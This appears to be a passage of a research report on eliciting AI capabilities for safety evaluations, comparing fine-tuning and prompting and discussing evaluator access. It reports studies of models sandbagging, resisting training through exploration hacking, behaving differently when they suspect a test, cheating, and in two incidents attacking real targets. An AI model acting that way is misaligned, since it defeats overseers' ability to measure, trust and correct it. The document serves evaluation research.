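OpenAI's results are lower bounds. The training data covered only some of the relevant skills and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. The scaffolds were simple, without the subordinate agents that newer systems use. OpenAI also didn't train the rival open-weight models, so its comparison understates what an attacker could already do with them, though this doesn't affect the measured gain for gpt-oss.

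Fine-tuning may add more to a model with a specific gap in its training. In the protein experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, about $80 of fine-tuning restored an ability that data filtering had removed. Fine-tuning could add much more there because the models had never been trained on the relevant proteins, whereas gpt-oss had already been trained to do most of what the tests required.

### When better prompts beat training

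Fine-tuning does not always produce a higher score than prompting. *GEPA* (Dimakis, Stoica and colleagues, 2025) tested a program in which a language model reviews earlier attempts, writes down general lessons and revises the prompt. Across six tasks, the revised prompts outperformed reinforcement learning by 6 percent on average and by up to 20 percent. The program also needed up to 35 times fewer attempts, roughly 700 compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning.

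Dimakis and colleagues argue that a written account of a failure contains more information than a grader's single score. If a patch fails because the model misread a date format, a new prompt can warn about that format. Reinforcement learning has to find the same correction through many graded attempts. Reinforcement learning might have caught up with a larger budget, and the tasks were ordinary, so the model had no reason to refuse them. The result still shows that testers with limited time can get more from prompts than from training.

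The two software-repair studies described earlier showed that neither fine-tuning nor prompting is reliably better, so a tester who has both scores should use the higher one. The measured benefit of fine-tuning also depends on how much work went into the prompts. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from the research group Palisade, reports that later researchers often got much better results than a model's first evaluation did, because they had more experience with the model, put in more effort or were simply lucky. To address this, Palisade let outside teams compete to get the best AI performance in two hacking contests. A study that compares a fine-tuned model with one team's first prompts could easily overstate what the training contributed.

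### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

In Li and Liu's terms, the training that raised the score on the long-form biology questions from zero to 62.5 percent clearly elicited an ability rather than creating one, because it rewarded compliance and taught no biology. The training behind the later rise of 4.6 points could have done either, because its data included biology.

The number of examples a model needs in fine-tuning is a rough clue to whether it already had a skill. A model that improves greatly after 20 examples probably had most of the skill already, while one that needs 20,000 probably learned it during fine-tuning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that neither accuracy nor the number of examples cleanly separates the two cases. A single good example can eliminate many possible rules at once,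 so a model may learn something new from very little data.

They propose measuring how much useful information the model takes from the examples. Before each training step, the tester records the loss on the next example, which shows how badly the model predicted the answer. The tester adds up these losses over the first pass through the data, then subtracts what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

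$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L$$

In this formula, EDL stands for excess description length, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ before the model trains on it, and $L$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and both start with a loss of 2.2 bits per example and finish at 0.2. The first stays at 2.2 for ten examples and then drops to 0.2, so its total excess above the final loss is $10 \times 2 = 20$ bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 examples, with an average excess of 1 bit, for a total of 100 bits. The first model needed a fifth as much information to reach the same loss, which suggests that it had more of the ability before training.

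Some of the information may concern only the format of the answers. A model that writes "the answer is B" where the test expects "B" will have a high loss at first and then improve suddenly, without any change in its knowledge. Donoway and colleagues show how this happens, and testers shouldn't mistake the early jump for a new skill. Their paper consists of theory and simplified models and gives no cut-off above which a real model counts as having learned something new. The measure also needs examples with correct answers, so it doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning.

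Transfer to other tasks provides a second clue. If training a model to repair programs in one language also makes it better at repairing them in five others, the training probably drew on a broader skill. If the model improves only on problems almost identical to the examples, it may have memorised a method. The gpt-oss cyber test measured transfer by training the model on easier challenges and testing it on professional ones. The gain was small, so there is little sign that the training revealed or taught anything of general use.

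If the test tasks are very similar to the training tasks, even a weak model may learn a shortcut that solves them. But if they are very different, the training may fail to fix whatever was holding the model back, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. Testers can report results on tasks with varying similarity to the training data to show where the improvement stops.

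A tester can also give a weaker model the same training. Suppose the training raises a strong model's score from 20 to 60 percent and a weak model's from 15 to 55. The data then probably taught both models most of what they needed. If the weak model reaches only 18 percent, the strong one must have had something the weak one lacked, either the ability itself or a greater capacity to learn. Davidson and colleagues found that many techniques start to work only once a model is large enough, so this comparison alone can't show which it was.

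In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reduce this difficulty by training the same model on several behaviours. They adjust only a small random share of the trainable weights, then divide the result by what unrestricted training achieves. A ratio near 1 means the limited training was almost as effective. A model should need fewer adjustments to show a behaviour it already has than to learn a new one.

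One of their tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes pretends to have run code. Other researchers had searched extensively and found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 percent of the adjustable weights, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. With unrestricted training, the difference disappeared. A tester who fine-tunes as hard as possible may therefore get the highest score but lose the evidence about where that score came from.

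Kane and colleagues studied models' tendencies rather than their capabilities. Any of these models could write an angry reply if it had to, but a model that doesn't know how to repair a certain program has to learn how. The method also failed on one behaviour, which was leaving a list of tasks half finished. Even a model that already had this habit was slow to pick it up. The design is promising for capability tests, but it would need trials with skills whose origin the researchers know.

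### What a test has to bound

Whether this distinction matters depends on the danger being tested. In a 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Josh Clymer separates two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most a human adversary could get out of a model through prompting, scaffolding or training. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might perform if real use brought out behaviour that the tests missed.

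When the adversary is human, testers should be allowed to teach the model if the adversary could teach it too. Clymer's example of a suitable test team is 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are more skilled, so if they can't do something, the terrorists probably can't either.

This comparison holds only while conditions stay the same. No team can represent the whole research community, so a developer has to repeat the test as scaffolds and training methods improve.

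When the danger comes from the model's own behaviour in use, teaching it new skills can make the test misleading. Suppose a company tests whether its coding agent could secretly insert flaws into software by first training it on thousands of examples of how to do so. A high score may then reflect a skill that the deployed agent doesn't have. The company needs training that removes whatever is holding the model back while adding as little new skill as possible. Evidence from data, transfer and comparison models is useful here.

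Clymer's argument about helpful-only models may also explain the small gains from fine-tuning gpt-oss. Some causes of poor performance, such as an aversion to harmful tasks, affect many kinds of work, so general training tends to remove them. Task-specific training helps more when a weakness appears almost exclusively in the dangerous task, as deliberate sandbagging or a gap in knowledge can.

### Why fine-tuning can miss a model's best performance

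A fine-tuned score is still only a lower bound on what a model can do. Clymer expects that when fine-tuning falls short, the cause will often be mundane, such as a poor training signal. Training a model to imitate people can make it lose methods that suit it better, as the RE-Bench example showed. Reinforcement learning avoids this, but it needs graders who can recognise good work. Graders can compensate for a while by spending a week checking what a model produced in five minutes. If the work becomes too advanced for them to judge, training may teach the model to exploit their mistakes.

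Fine-tuning is also limited by cost, because expert demonstrations are expensive and a handful may not be enough to change how the model works. An evaluator who trains a model on 30 examples and sees no improvement has learned that 30 were too few, but not necessarily that the model lacks the ability.

Training also minimizes the average loss across tasks. If a model underperforms on one task in 1,000, correcting that task barely changes the average, so the weakness may remain. This is harmless when the evaluator wants an overall score, but it matters if a single success on that task would be enough to cause serious harm.

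Reinforcement learning can miss a good strategy because the model never tries it. Clymer's example is hiding messages inside ordinary text, which can be done in many ways. A model may be good at some that no human would think to suggest. Training makes successful attempts more frequent, but the whole training run can go toward improving a mediocre method.

Finally, a model may develop some abilities while it works. An agent that spends a month on a project could learn from its notes and mistakes and become far more skilled than it was on the first day. Clymer suggests that the agent could do this using learning habits it acquired on shorter tasks, and that developers may be unable to train it directly over such long periods. A fine-tuning experiment that uses hour-long tasks would not measure this improvement, even if the training went well.

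## Can prompting find abilities that a model is hiding?

Prompting sometimes finds a hidden ability, but testers can't rely on it. Researchers have built models to hide an ability and then tried to recover it. Prompts worked on some multiple-choice questions but failed in harder cases, while training on correct examples of the task usually brought the ability back. Training added little in OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, but that work addressed a different question, because the model showed no sign of hiding an ability.

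### What each kind of test takes for granted

*When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) examines what a tester has to assume about a model before believing its score. Without fine-tuning, the tester has to assume that the model isn't gaming the test. A model that recognises the test and has some reason to look weak can give wrong answers, and nothing in the test penalises it. With fine-tuning, the training program changes the weights in response to every wrong answer, so the tester only has to assume that the model can't resist the training.

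Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that testers can stop an advanced model from recognising a test, because checking something is often easier than constructing it. For example, a computer can easily multiply two large primes to confirm that they are the factors of a huge number, but finding those factors may be impractical. Similarly, a tester has to build a convincing imitation of real use, while the model only has to spot a flaw in it. A cautious model could also treat every situation as a test until it saw evidence that no tester could fake.

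How a model could resist training depends on the method. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so a model could resist it by never making a good attempt, which is called exploration hacking. Suppose a model gives a correct answer only once in a million attempts. By Li and Liu's formula, training with the reward and penalty from the leap-year example would multiply its odds of success by about 148, which would raise its success rate to just 0.015 percent. In practice, the tester would probably never see a success.

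Training by imitation prevents that, because the tester supplies the correct answers. To resist this training, a model would have to influence how it changes the model's own weights, which researchers call gradient hacking. Hubinger thinks this would take detailed knowledge of how small changes to the weights affect the model's thinking. He expects capability tests that use this kind of training to stay reliable until models far exceed human ability, except on models that can edit their own weights or keep a lasting record of commitments about how they will behave.

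Fine-tuning therefore rests on a safer assumption than prompting does. To hide an ability from prompting, a model must recognise that it is being tested and fail on purpose. To hide it from fine-tuning, the model must also resist learning from the examples it is trained to imitate, which is probably a rare skill. Hubinger also advised against regulations that build in tests without fine-tuning, because he thought future models were quite likely to game them. The EU Code requires developers to minimise the risk of deception in tests but lets them choose the method.

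His argument applies only to capability tests. Training a model to do something dangerous can show that it is able to, but not whether it would have done so by itself.

### Testing elicitation against a known answer

A password-locked model removes the usual doubt about whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or under-elicitation. Researchers train it to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, so they can measure the full ability with the password and then see how much of it other methods recover without it. If a model scores 20 percent without the password and 60 percent with it, a method that reaches 50 percent has recovered

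$$\frac{50 - 20}{60 - 20} = 75\%$$

of the hidden performance.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They locked models with about 7 billion parameters on writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code and answering multiple-choice questions. Training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while the multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations.

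The difference probably reflects how much a model can learn from each example. The correct letter out of four carries at most two bits of information and is easy to memorise. A complete program contains many correct choices in a row.

Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the model's abilities in the others, even when the researchers had given each area its own password. On general knowledge, how far the effect spread varied by subject.

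Poor demonstrations were much less effective. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, many of them wrong. The locked models then outperformed the weaker model but didn't reach their own full ability, even with more examples of the same quality. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw from its 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which it trained the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Even good reference answers fell short when the task was to explain faults in code, probably because the model couldn't imitate them closely.

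Reinforcement learning was less reliable than training on good demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability to write code and explain faults when the locked model's visible attempts were good enough to start from. It did worse in mathematics, where those attempts were very poor, and failed completely on models that produced random text. This is a problem for testing skills beyond any human expert's, because nobody could write the demonstrations and testers would have to rely on grading the model's own attempts.

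### Where prompts worked and where they failed

Greenblatt and colleagues did not consider their models a fair test of prompting, because they had made no special effort to protect the models against jailbreaks. Hofstätter and colleagues addressed this in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by adding a second kind of model that was harder to unlock. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

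On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the harder models. Hofstätter and colleagues found that combining techniques improved the results, but they recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

The length of the answers may explain the difference between the tasks. A prompt only has to get past the lock for a moment to obtain one correct letter, but it has to keep working throughout a program. If a prompt succeeds at each of 100 steps with a probability of 99 percent, and the steps are independent, the chance that it works all the way through is

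$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

Many dangerous tasks are long, and a tester who has checked a prompting method only on multiple-choice questions has little reason to trust it on long tasks.

### Looking for sandbaggers without knowing which they are

In those experiments, the researchers knew that every locked model was hiding abilities. A real evaluator doesn't know whether a model is hiding any, and may wrongly conclude that it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well evaluators can distinguish models that hide abilities from models that don't.

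One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. A second team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging, and could compare the five with a small model it knew to be honest. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90 percent for a sandbagger or at most 50 percent for an honest model. The second team worked for up to 160 person-hours without training access, then for up to 80 more with it.

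| Model | What it was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team got only Oak right in the first phase, and only Cedar and Maple in the second. It would have done better by calling every model honest. Taylor and colleagues think the rules encouraged the team to overstate its confidence, since an estimate of 75 percent could never count as catching a sandbagger. But the team wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed, which was a serious mistake under any scoring rule.

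Prompting caused much of the trouble. The team tried solved examples and 16 other prompts, and looked for suspiciously large improvements. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. Different prompts also helped different models, so the trusted model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

The team also misjudged Yew, a copy of the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The team expected more from a model of that size, so it read Yew's ordinary mistakes as signs of sandbagging.

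In an earlier practice round with simpler models, however, the team used only prompts and transcripts. It caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. Prompting can therefore expose crude sandbagging, but a tester who finds nothing can't rule out a more skilful kind.

The team also tried probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to an honest model's habit of using double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Using probes requires access to a model's internals but not permission to change its weights.

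### What one demonstration recovered

With training access, the team fine-tuned every model except Yew on a single correct answer from a stronger model. Cedar improved on every task where it had been holding back, and scored higher than it did with its password. The team ran out of time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the hacking challenges. After the game, the researchers found that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points.

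During the game, the team had trained Oak on other tasks instead. Oak's hacking score didn't change, and the team lowered its estimate from 93 to 49 percent. By contrast, training Cedar on almost any task had improved its scores on the rest, because it was holding back broadly. Testers of dangerous capabilities may prefer to train on a harmless substitute, but a model that hides only the dangerous skill could pass such a test, so the demonstrations need to come from the task itself.

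Honest models sometimes improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and another raised the trusted model's score on a set of reasoning problems by the same amount. At tic-tac-toe, most models scored nearly 100 percent, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

A jump in score is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, even if training never misses a sandbagger. To take an invented case, suppose that 5 percent of models sandbag, that training raises the score of every one of them, and that it also raises the scores of a third of honest models. The probability that a model whose score rises is a sandbagger is then

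$$\frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.33} \approx 14\%$$

The size of the gain from training can also mislead evaluators about how much a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so well over half of the gain from training came from something other than removing the lock. The demonstration may have taught the model something, or corrected ordinary under-elicitation.

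Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They advise developers to train models on tasks like those in the test as a precaution. This suits an evaluator who needs to know how capable a model could be, because the higher score counts regardless of what caused the increase. However, a developer would still not know whether its model is deceptive.

The team trained the models to comply with harmful requests, which cut refusals almost to zero, but the sandbaggers did no better on the tests and often did worse. Hofstätter and colleagues had earlier unlocked models with this kind of training, though Taylor and colleagues point out that such studies often used training data much closer to the tests. A helpful-only version of a model may therefore still hide abilities, even if it answers every question.

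The researchers also added random noise to the weights to try to disrupt whatever held the sandbaggers back. For each task, they divided the model's best score with noise by its score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was hiding an ability and 1.04 on tasks where it was performing well. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger reliably.

### Can a model resist the training itself?

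Hubinger's worry about reinforcement learning now has experimental support. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models with 14 billion parameters to resist reinforcement learning, then used it to try to elicit their hidden abilities in biology and AI research. The more strongly trained models resisted. On a coding test, one of them passed about 20 percent of the checks when it was hiding its ability and about 65 percent otherwise, and reinforcement learning hardly narrowed the gap.

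The same models performed normally on other tasks, and some kept improving on them. A tester would have seen training work on everything except the dangerous task, and could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability. One part of the study copied the approach OpenAI used for biology in its gpt-oss experiment. A lack of improvement under reinforcement learning therefore can't rule out that gpt-oss was hiding an ability, though the study doesn't suggest that it was.

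Training on correct examples restored the abilities quickly. In biology, ten training steps brought a model back to full performance on the main test. On the coding test, even the most resistant model recovered after about 100 steps, although the examples came from a smaller model. Jang and colleagues had kept only the smaller model's high-quality answers, which may be why these examples worked better than the error-filled ones in the 2024 study. They treat the result as a basic check, because testers often won't have complete correct examples of the tasks that worry them most.

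Detailed grading also made resistance harder. If a grader marks answers only right or wrong, a model can avoid any reward by failing every time. Partial credit gives some failed attempts higher scores than others, so training can reinforce the better ones. Testers who have to use reinforcement learning can therefore make it more reliable by choosing tasks with many separate checks.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether leading commercial models would behave this way without special training. The models rarely showed this kind of resistance when told only that they were in training, but did so more often when the researchers also suggested reasons or strategies for underperforming.

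In a second experiment, the researchers left information about the training in files for 12 models to find, and ran 20 trials per model. Depending on how much the files revealed, a model acting as judge classified 43 to 56 of the 240 responses (18 to 23 percent) as exploration hacking. Even 18 percent is surprisingly high for models that the researchers believe don't do this spontaneously. But a few models accounted for much of it, and many others reasoned about the training without acting on it. Occasional bad answers also wouldn't stop a long training run from working, because the good ones would still earn rewards.

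### How often models suspect a test

A model has to recognise tests to hold back only during them, and newer models recognise tests more often. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during audits of its behaviour. In 43 percent of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for the older Opus 5.

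cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The figure is certainly not a rate of sandbagging. These audits looked at conduct, and a model that suspects a test may simply behave more carefully.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it measured honesty rather than ability. But if believing it is being tested can change a model's honesty this much, evaluators can't assume that it doesn't also change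 the model's effort.

In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that within a few months Chinese models had gone from showing almost no awareness of tests to showing nearly as much as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. If a developer publishes a model's weights, evaluators can at least respond by training the model themselves.

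Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. Making a test more realistic may therefore not be enough to stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested.

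Suspicion alone doesn't produce sandbagging. By the end of 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but had found no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra showed that models have since become better at underperforming strategically.

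For now, the simplest check is to read a model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. If that continues, evaluators will have to make more use of methods that don't rely on reading the model's reasoning, such as training on demonstrations.

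### How far artificial locks resemble real ones

Results from artificial models are better evidence that prompting can fail on real models than that fine-tuning will succeed on them. A single model like Cedar proves that an ability can stay hidden through a determined search with prompts. It doesn't show how often this happens, but an evaluator who claims that a model lacks an ability has to allow for the possibility. The claim that training recovers hidden abilities has to hold for models that nobody has built yet, and a handful of artificial examples can't establish that.

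Artificial locks may be unusually easy to open. They follow a simple rule, while whether a real model hides an ability could depend on context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the hidden skill directly, which may have made it easier to recover than a skill that a model picked up by chance. When they built very small models with the lock from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked later. That was still a small number of examples, but the task was a toy one.

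In other ways, the artificial models are harder to catch than real sandbagging models would be today. The researchers trained the sandbagging models in the auditing game to underperform without having to reason about it. A current model that decided to sandbag would probably have to work out when and how to do it, and its written reasoning might show this. Taylor and colleagues also had a team of experts trying to fool the testers, which is more like a dishonest developer hiding a model's abilities than a model learning to sandbag by accident in training.

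The results therefore apply best when a developer hid the ability, whether or not it meant to. A company could lock a model on purpose to get it past an outside evaluator, or try to remove a dangerous ability and only hide it. Either case would closely resemble the experiments, and a few good demonstrations would probably expose the ability. The evidence is much thinner for a model that sandbags to protect its own goals. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model might perform well on tasks that look like training and keep sandbagging on others.

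An evaluator who is worried about such a model shouldn't assume that a single demonstration will be enough because it unlocked Cedar. If one example produces no improvement, the next step is to train on more examples from the dangerous task itself and check the result on problems that look different from the training set.

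## Can outside evaluators get the access, time and money?

Independent evaluators can often afford a small fine-tuning experiment, but developers of closed models rarely permit one. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested models by querying them through an interface before release. Some evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, have received versions with fewer restrictions. Requiring task-specific fine-tuning in every capability test would be hardest on evaluators with little control over the model they are testing.

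### What a fine-tuning test would cost

Evaluators rarely publish what such a test costs them, so these figures are rough estimates. At the prices used earlier, computing time for one modest run on a large model would cost between $300 and $9,000. Matching the strong attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment would take a computing budget of at least $1 million.

The largest models are also harder to train because the whole model has to fit in the chips' memory at once. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, which covers the weight, its gradient and some running averages. For a model with a trillion parameters, on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, that means

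$$\frac{10^{12} \times 16 \text{ bytes}}{80 \times 10^{9} \text{ bytes per chip}} = 200 \text{ chips}$$

At 4 dollars per chip per hour, the evaluator would pay about 19,000 dollars a day. Low-rank adaptation needs only about 2 bytes of memory per frozen weight, so 25 chips, at 2,400 dollars a day, would nearly be enough. Either way, the evaluator needs engineers who know how to spread a model over many chips. Without them, the evaluator could configure the run badly and mistake the resulting low score for a limit of the model.

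Expert time can easily cost more than computing. Suppose a biologist charges $100 an hour and takes four hours to write and check one correct solution to a laboratory problem. That solution costs $400. A single good demonstration was often enough to unlock the artificial models that Greenblatt and colleagues built, but a set of 300 would cost $120,000 and take 1,200 hours, or five weeks for six people working full time. An evaluator might therefore be able to check for sandbagging on a small budget, but might not be able to match the effort of a state laboratory at all.

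Developers have started to pay some of these costs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, so a million-dollar fine-tuning experiment would use at most half a percent of one partner's annual share. But the money has to cover every kind of evaluation, and Anthropic admits that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. It also wants evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they assess, which is difficult if those companies pay for the most expensive tests.

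### Too little time to train

Evaluators have often had too little time even for thorough prompting. In September 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini before their release and reported that it couldn't put a confident upper bound on their abilities in the time it had. A year later, UK AISI and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a January 2026 study of evaluators' access by Charnock and colleagues. The EU Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time.

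Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build their own scaffolds or repeat tests that failed. Fine-tuning adds steps, since the team has to prepare data, train the model, look for faults and train again before running the test. Evaluators can collect the examples and rehearse the whole procedure on an open-weight model in advance, but they still have to find suitable settings for the new model, which may take several runs.

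Starting on an unfinished version of a model gives evaluators more time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates. But the model may change before release, so results from the early version might not apply to the final one. Training data carries over better than scores, and an evaluator who has already fine-tuned the early version can repeat the run on the final one fairly quickly.

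### Could a strict rule exclude independent evaluators?

A developer already has the weights, computing cluster and engineers needed to fine-tune its model. If a protocol accepted only fine-tuned results, the developer could comply by itself, but an outside evaluator that can only prompt the model could not. The evaluator would have to drop out or endorse a test it hadn't run. The test would be more demanding, but the public would have less independent evidence about the result, because only the developer, which has the most to gain from a low score, could run it.

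The EU Code has an exemption for developers that search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. If "qualified" came to mean able to fine-tune a model with a trillion parameters, fewer evaluators would qualify, and developers could use the exemption more often.

On the other hand, a strict fine-tuning requirement might lead developers to grant the access that evaluators now lack. A company that needed outside evaluators to test a fine-tuned version of its model would have a good reason to build a training interface for them. This would work only if the requirement applied to the developer, since evaluators can't comply without the developer's permission.

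Evaluators can fine-tune a model without permission once its weights are public, but their results then come too late to affect the decision to release them.

### Three levels of access

The January study by Charnock and colleagues divides evaluators' access into three parts: what they can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one below it.

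| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, including unfinished and helpful-only versions; its raw reasoning; safety filters on or off | Topics left out of the training data, standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
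| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks its words; the probabilities it gives them | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods, settings for tools | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test result |

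The lowest access level includes a helpful-only version of the model, and the second adds task-specific fine-tuning by imitation. Reinforcement learning doesn't fit neatly into either of the upper levels. It requires more than an interface that accepts only example answers, but a developer could let evaluators supply a grader without showing them any gradients.

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the EU Code, though they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. They regard AL1 as current best practice and the minimum that signatories owe external evaluators, AL2 as the state of the art, and AL3 as more innovative than that. If they are right, a developer can meet the minimum without letting outsiders fine-tune its model.

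Actual practice doesn't match these levels well. The evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 got less time than even AL1 calls for. The team cites a fine-tuning service that OpenAI offered in 2023 as evidence that AL2 is the state of the art, but OpenAI has since closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers. An evaluator who needs that kind of access now has to negotiate for it.

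### What deeper access would add

Charnock and colleagues say deeper access should help evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities, because they could use methods that ordinary queries don't allow. It should also reduce false alarms, because evaluators would have more time and context to repeat a surprising result and find its cause. Outsiders could also check how a developer produced its own figures, such as whether it tested a fine-tuned version.

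Even access to probabilities, without any training, can reveal an ability that ordinary sampling would miss. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.1 percent. The chance that it never gives this answer in 100 attempts is

$$0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$$

so a tester who samples will probably see nothing, while one who can read the probabilities learns the figure from a single query. This saves time on short answers, but it is much less useful for a long laboratory plan, which can be correct in many different wordings.

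One kind of access can't fully replace another. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information does little for evaluators who don't have time to read it, and that deeper access to the model usually takes longer to use. Permission to fine-tune would add little to a test that has to finish in four days.

### Security risks and their remedies

Deeper access increases the risk of leaks and misuse. Evaluators may be able to work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns. Others could use the evaluators' fine-tuning data to misuse a model, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyber attack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

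Incidents at METR show that everyday security problems matter too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let its software use public AI models, and ran up a large bill. The theft would have been far more serious if the key had given access to a model trained for biological attacks. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an exposed connection. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

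A configuration error connected a third party's hacking test to the public internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. OpenAI reports that the model found and used login details. A version trained for hacking could do more damage after the same mistake, so a fine-tuned model needs stricter containment than an ordinary one.

Charnock and colleagues think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably control these risks. Their main technical safeguard is a restricted interface for training or inspecting the model. Temporary accounts, permissions limited to what each person needs, and records of every action would reduce the damage from a stolen login. Contracts can forbid disclosure, and a developer can screen visitors or have them read sensitive documents in a supervised room.

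The remedies also take up the developer's staff time. To reduce this, the team suggests standard terms and a single contact person. Some more advanced privacy tools are not yet practical. For example, secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that hide data from the machine's owner, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

The team concludes that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading developers. This is plausible for training through an interface, which companies have already sold to ordinary customers. The case for AL3 is weaker because it relies mainly on practice in other industries and on research with open models. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

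### Training without handing over the weights

Evaluators can get evidence from fine-tuning without holding a copy of the model. The arrangements below differ in how much of the work evaluators do themselves and how much they have to take on trust.

| Arrangement | Who trains the model | What the evaluator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted training interface | The evaluator, with tools that the developer provides | That the interface trains the model properly and doesn't quietly remove data |
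| Work at the developer's offices | The evaluator, on the developer's computers | That the developer provides the right model and enough computing time |
| Training to the evaluator's specification | The developer | That the developer followed the instructions with real effort |
| Review of the developer's own experiment | The developer, by its own plan | All of the above, and that the developer reported its results fully |

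The evaluator can write a specification that sets the training examples, the grader and the length of training. The developer's engineers then carry out the run and return a version of the model for the evaluator to query, so the evaluator avoids most of the engineering difficulty of working with very large models. The evaluator can keep the final test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them.

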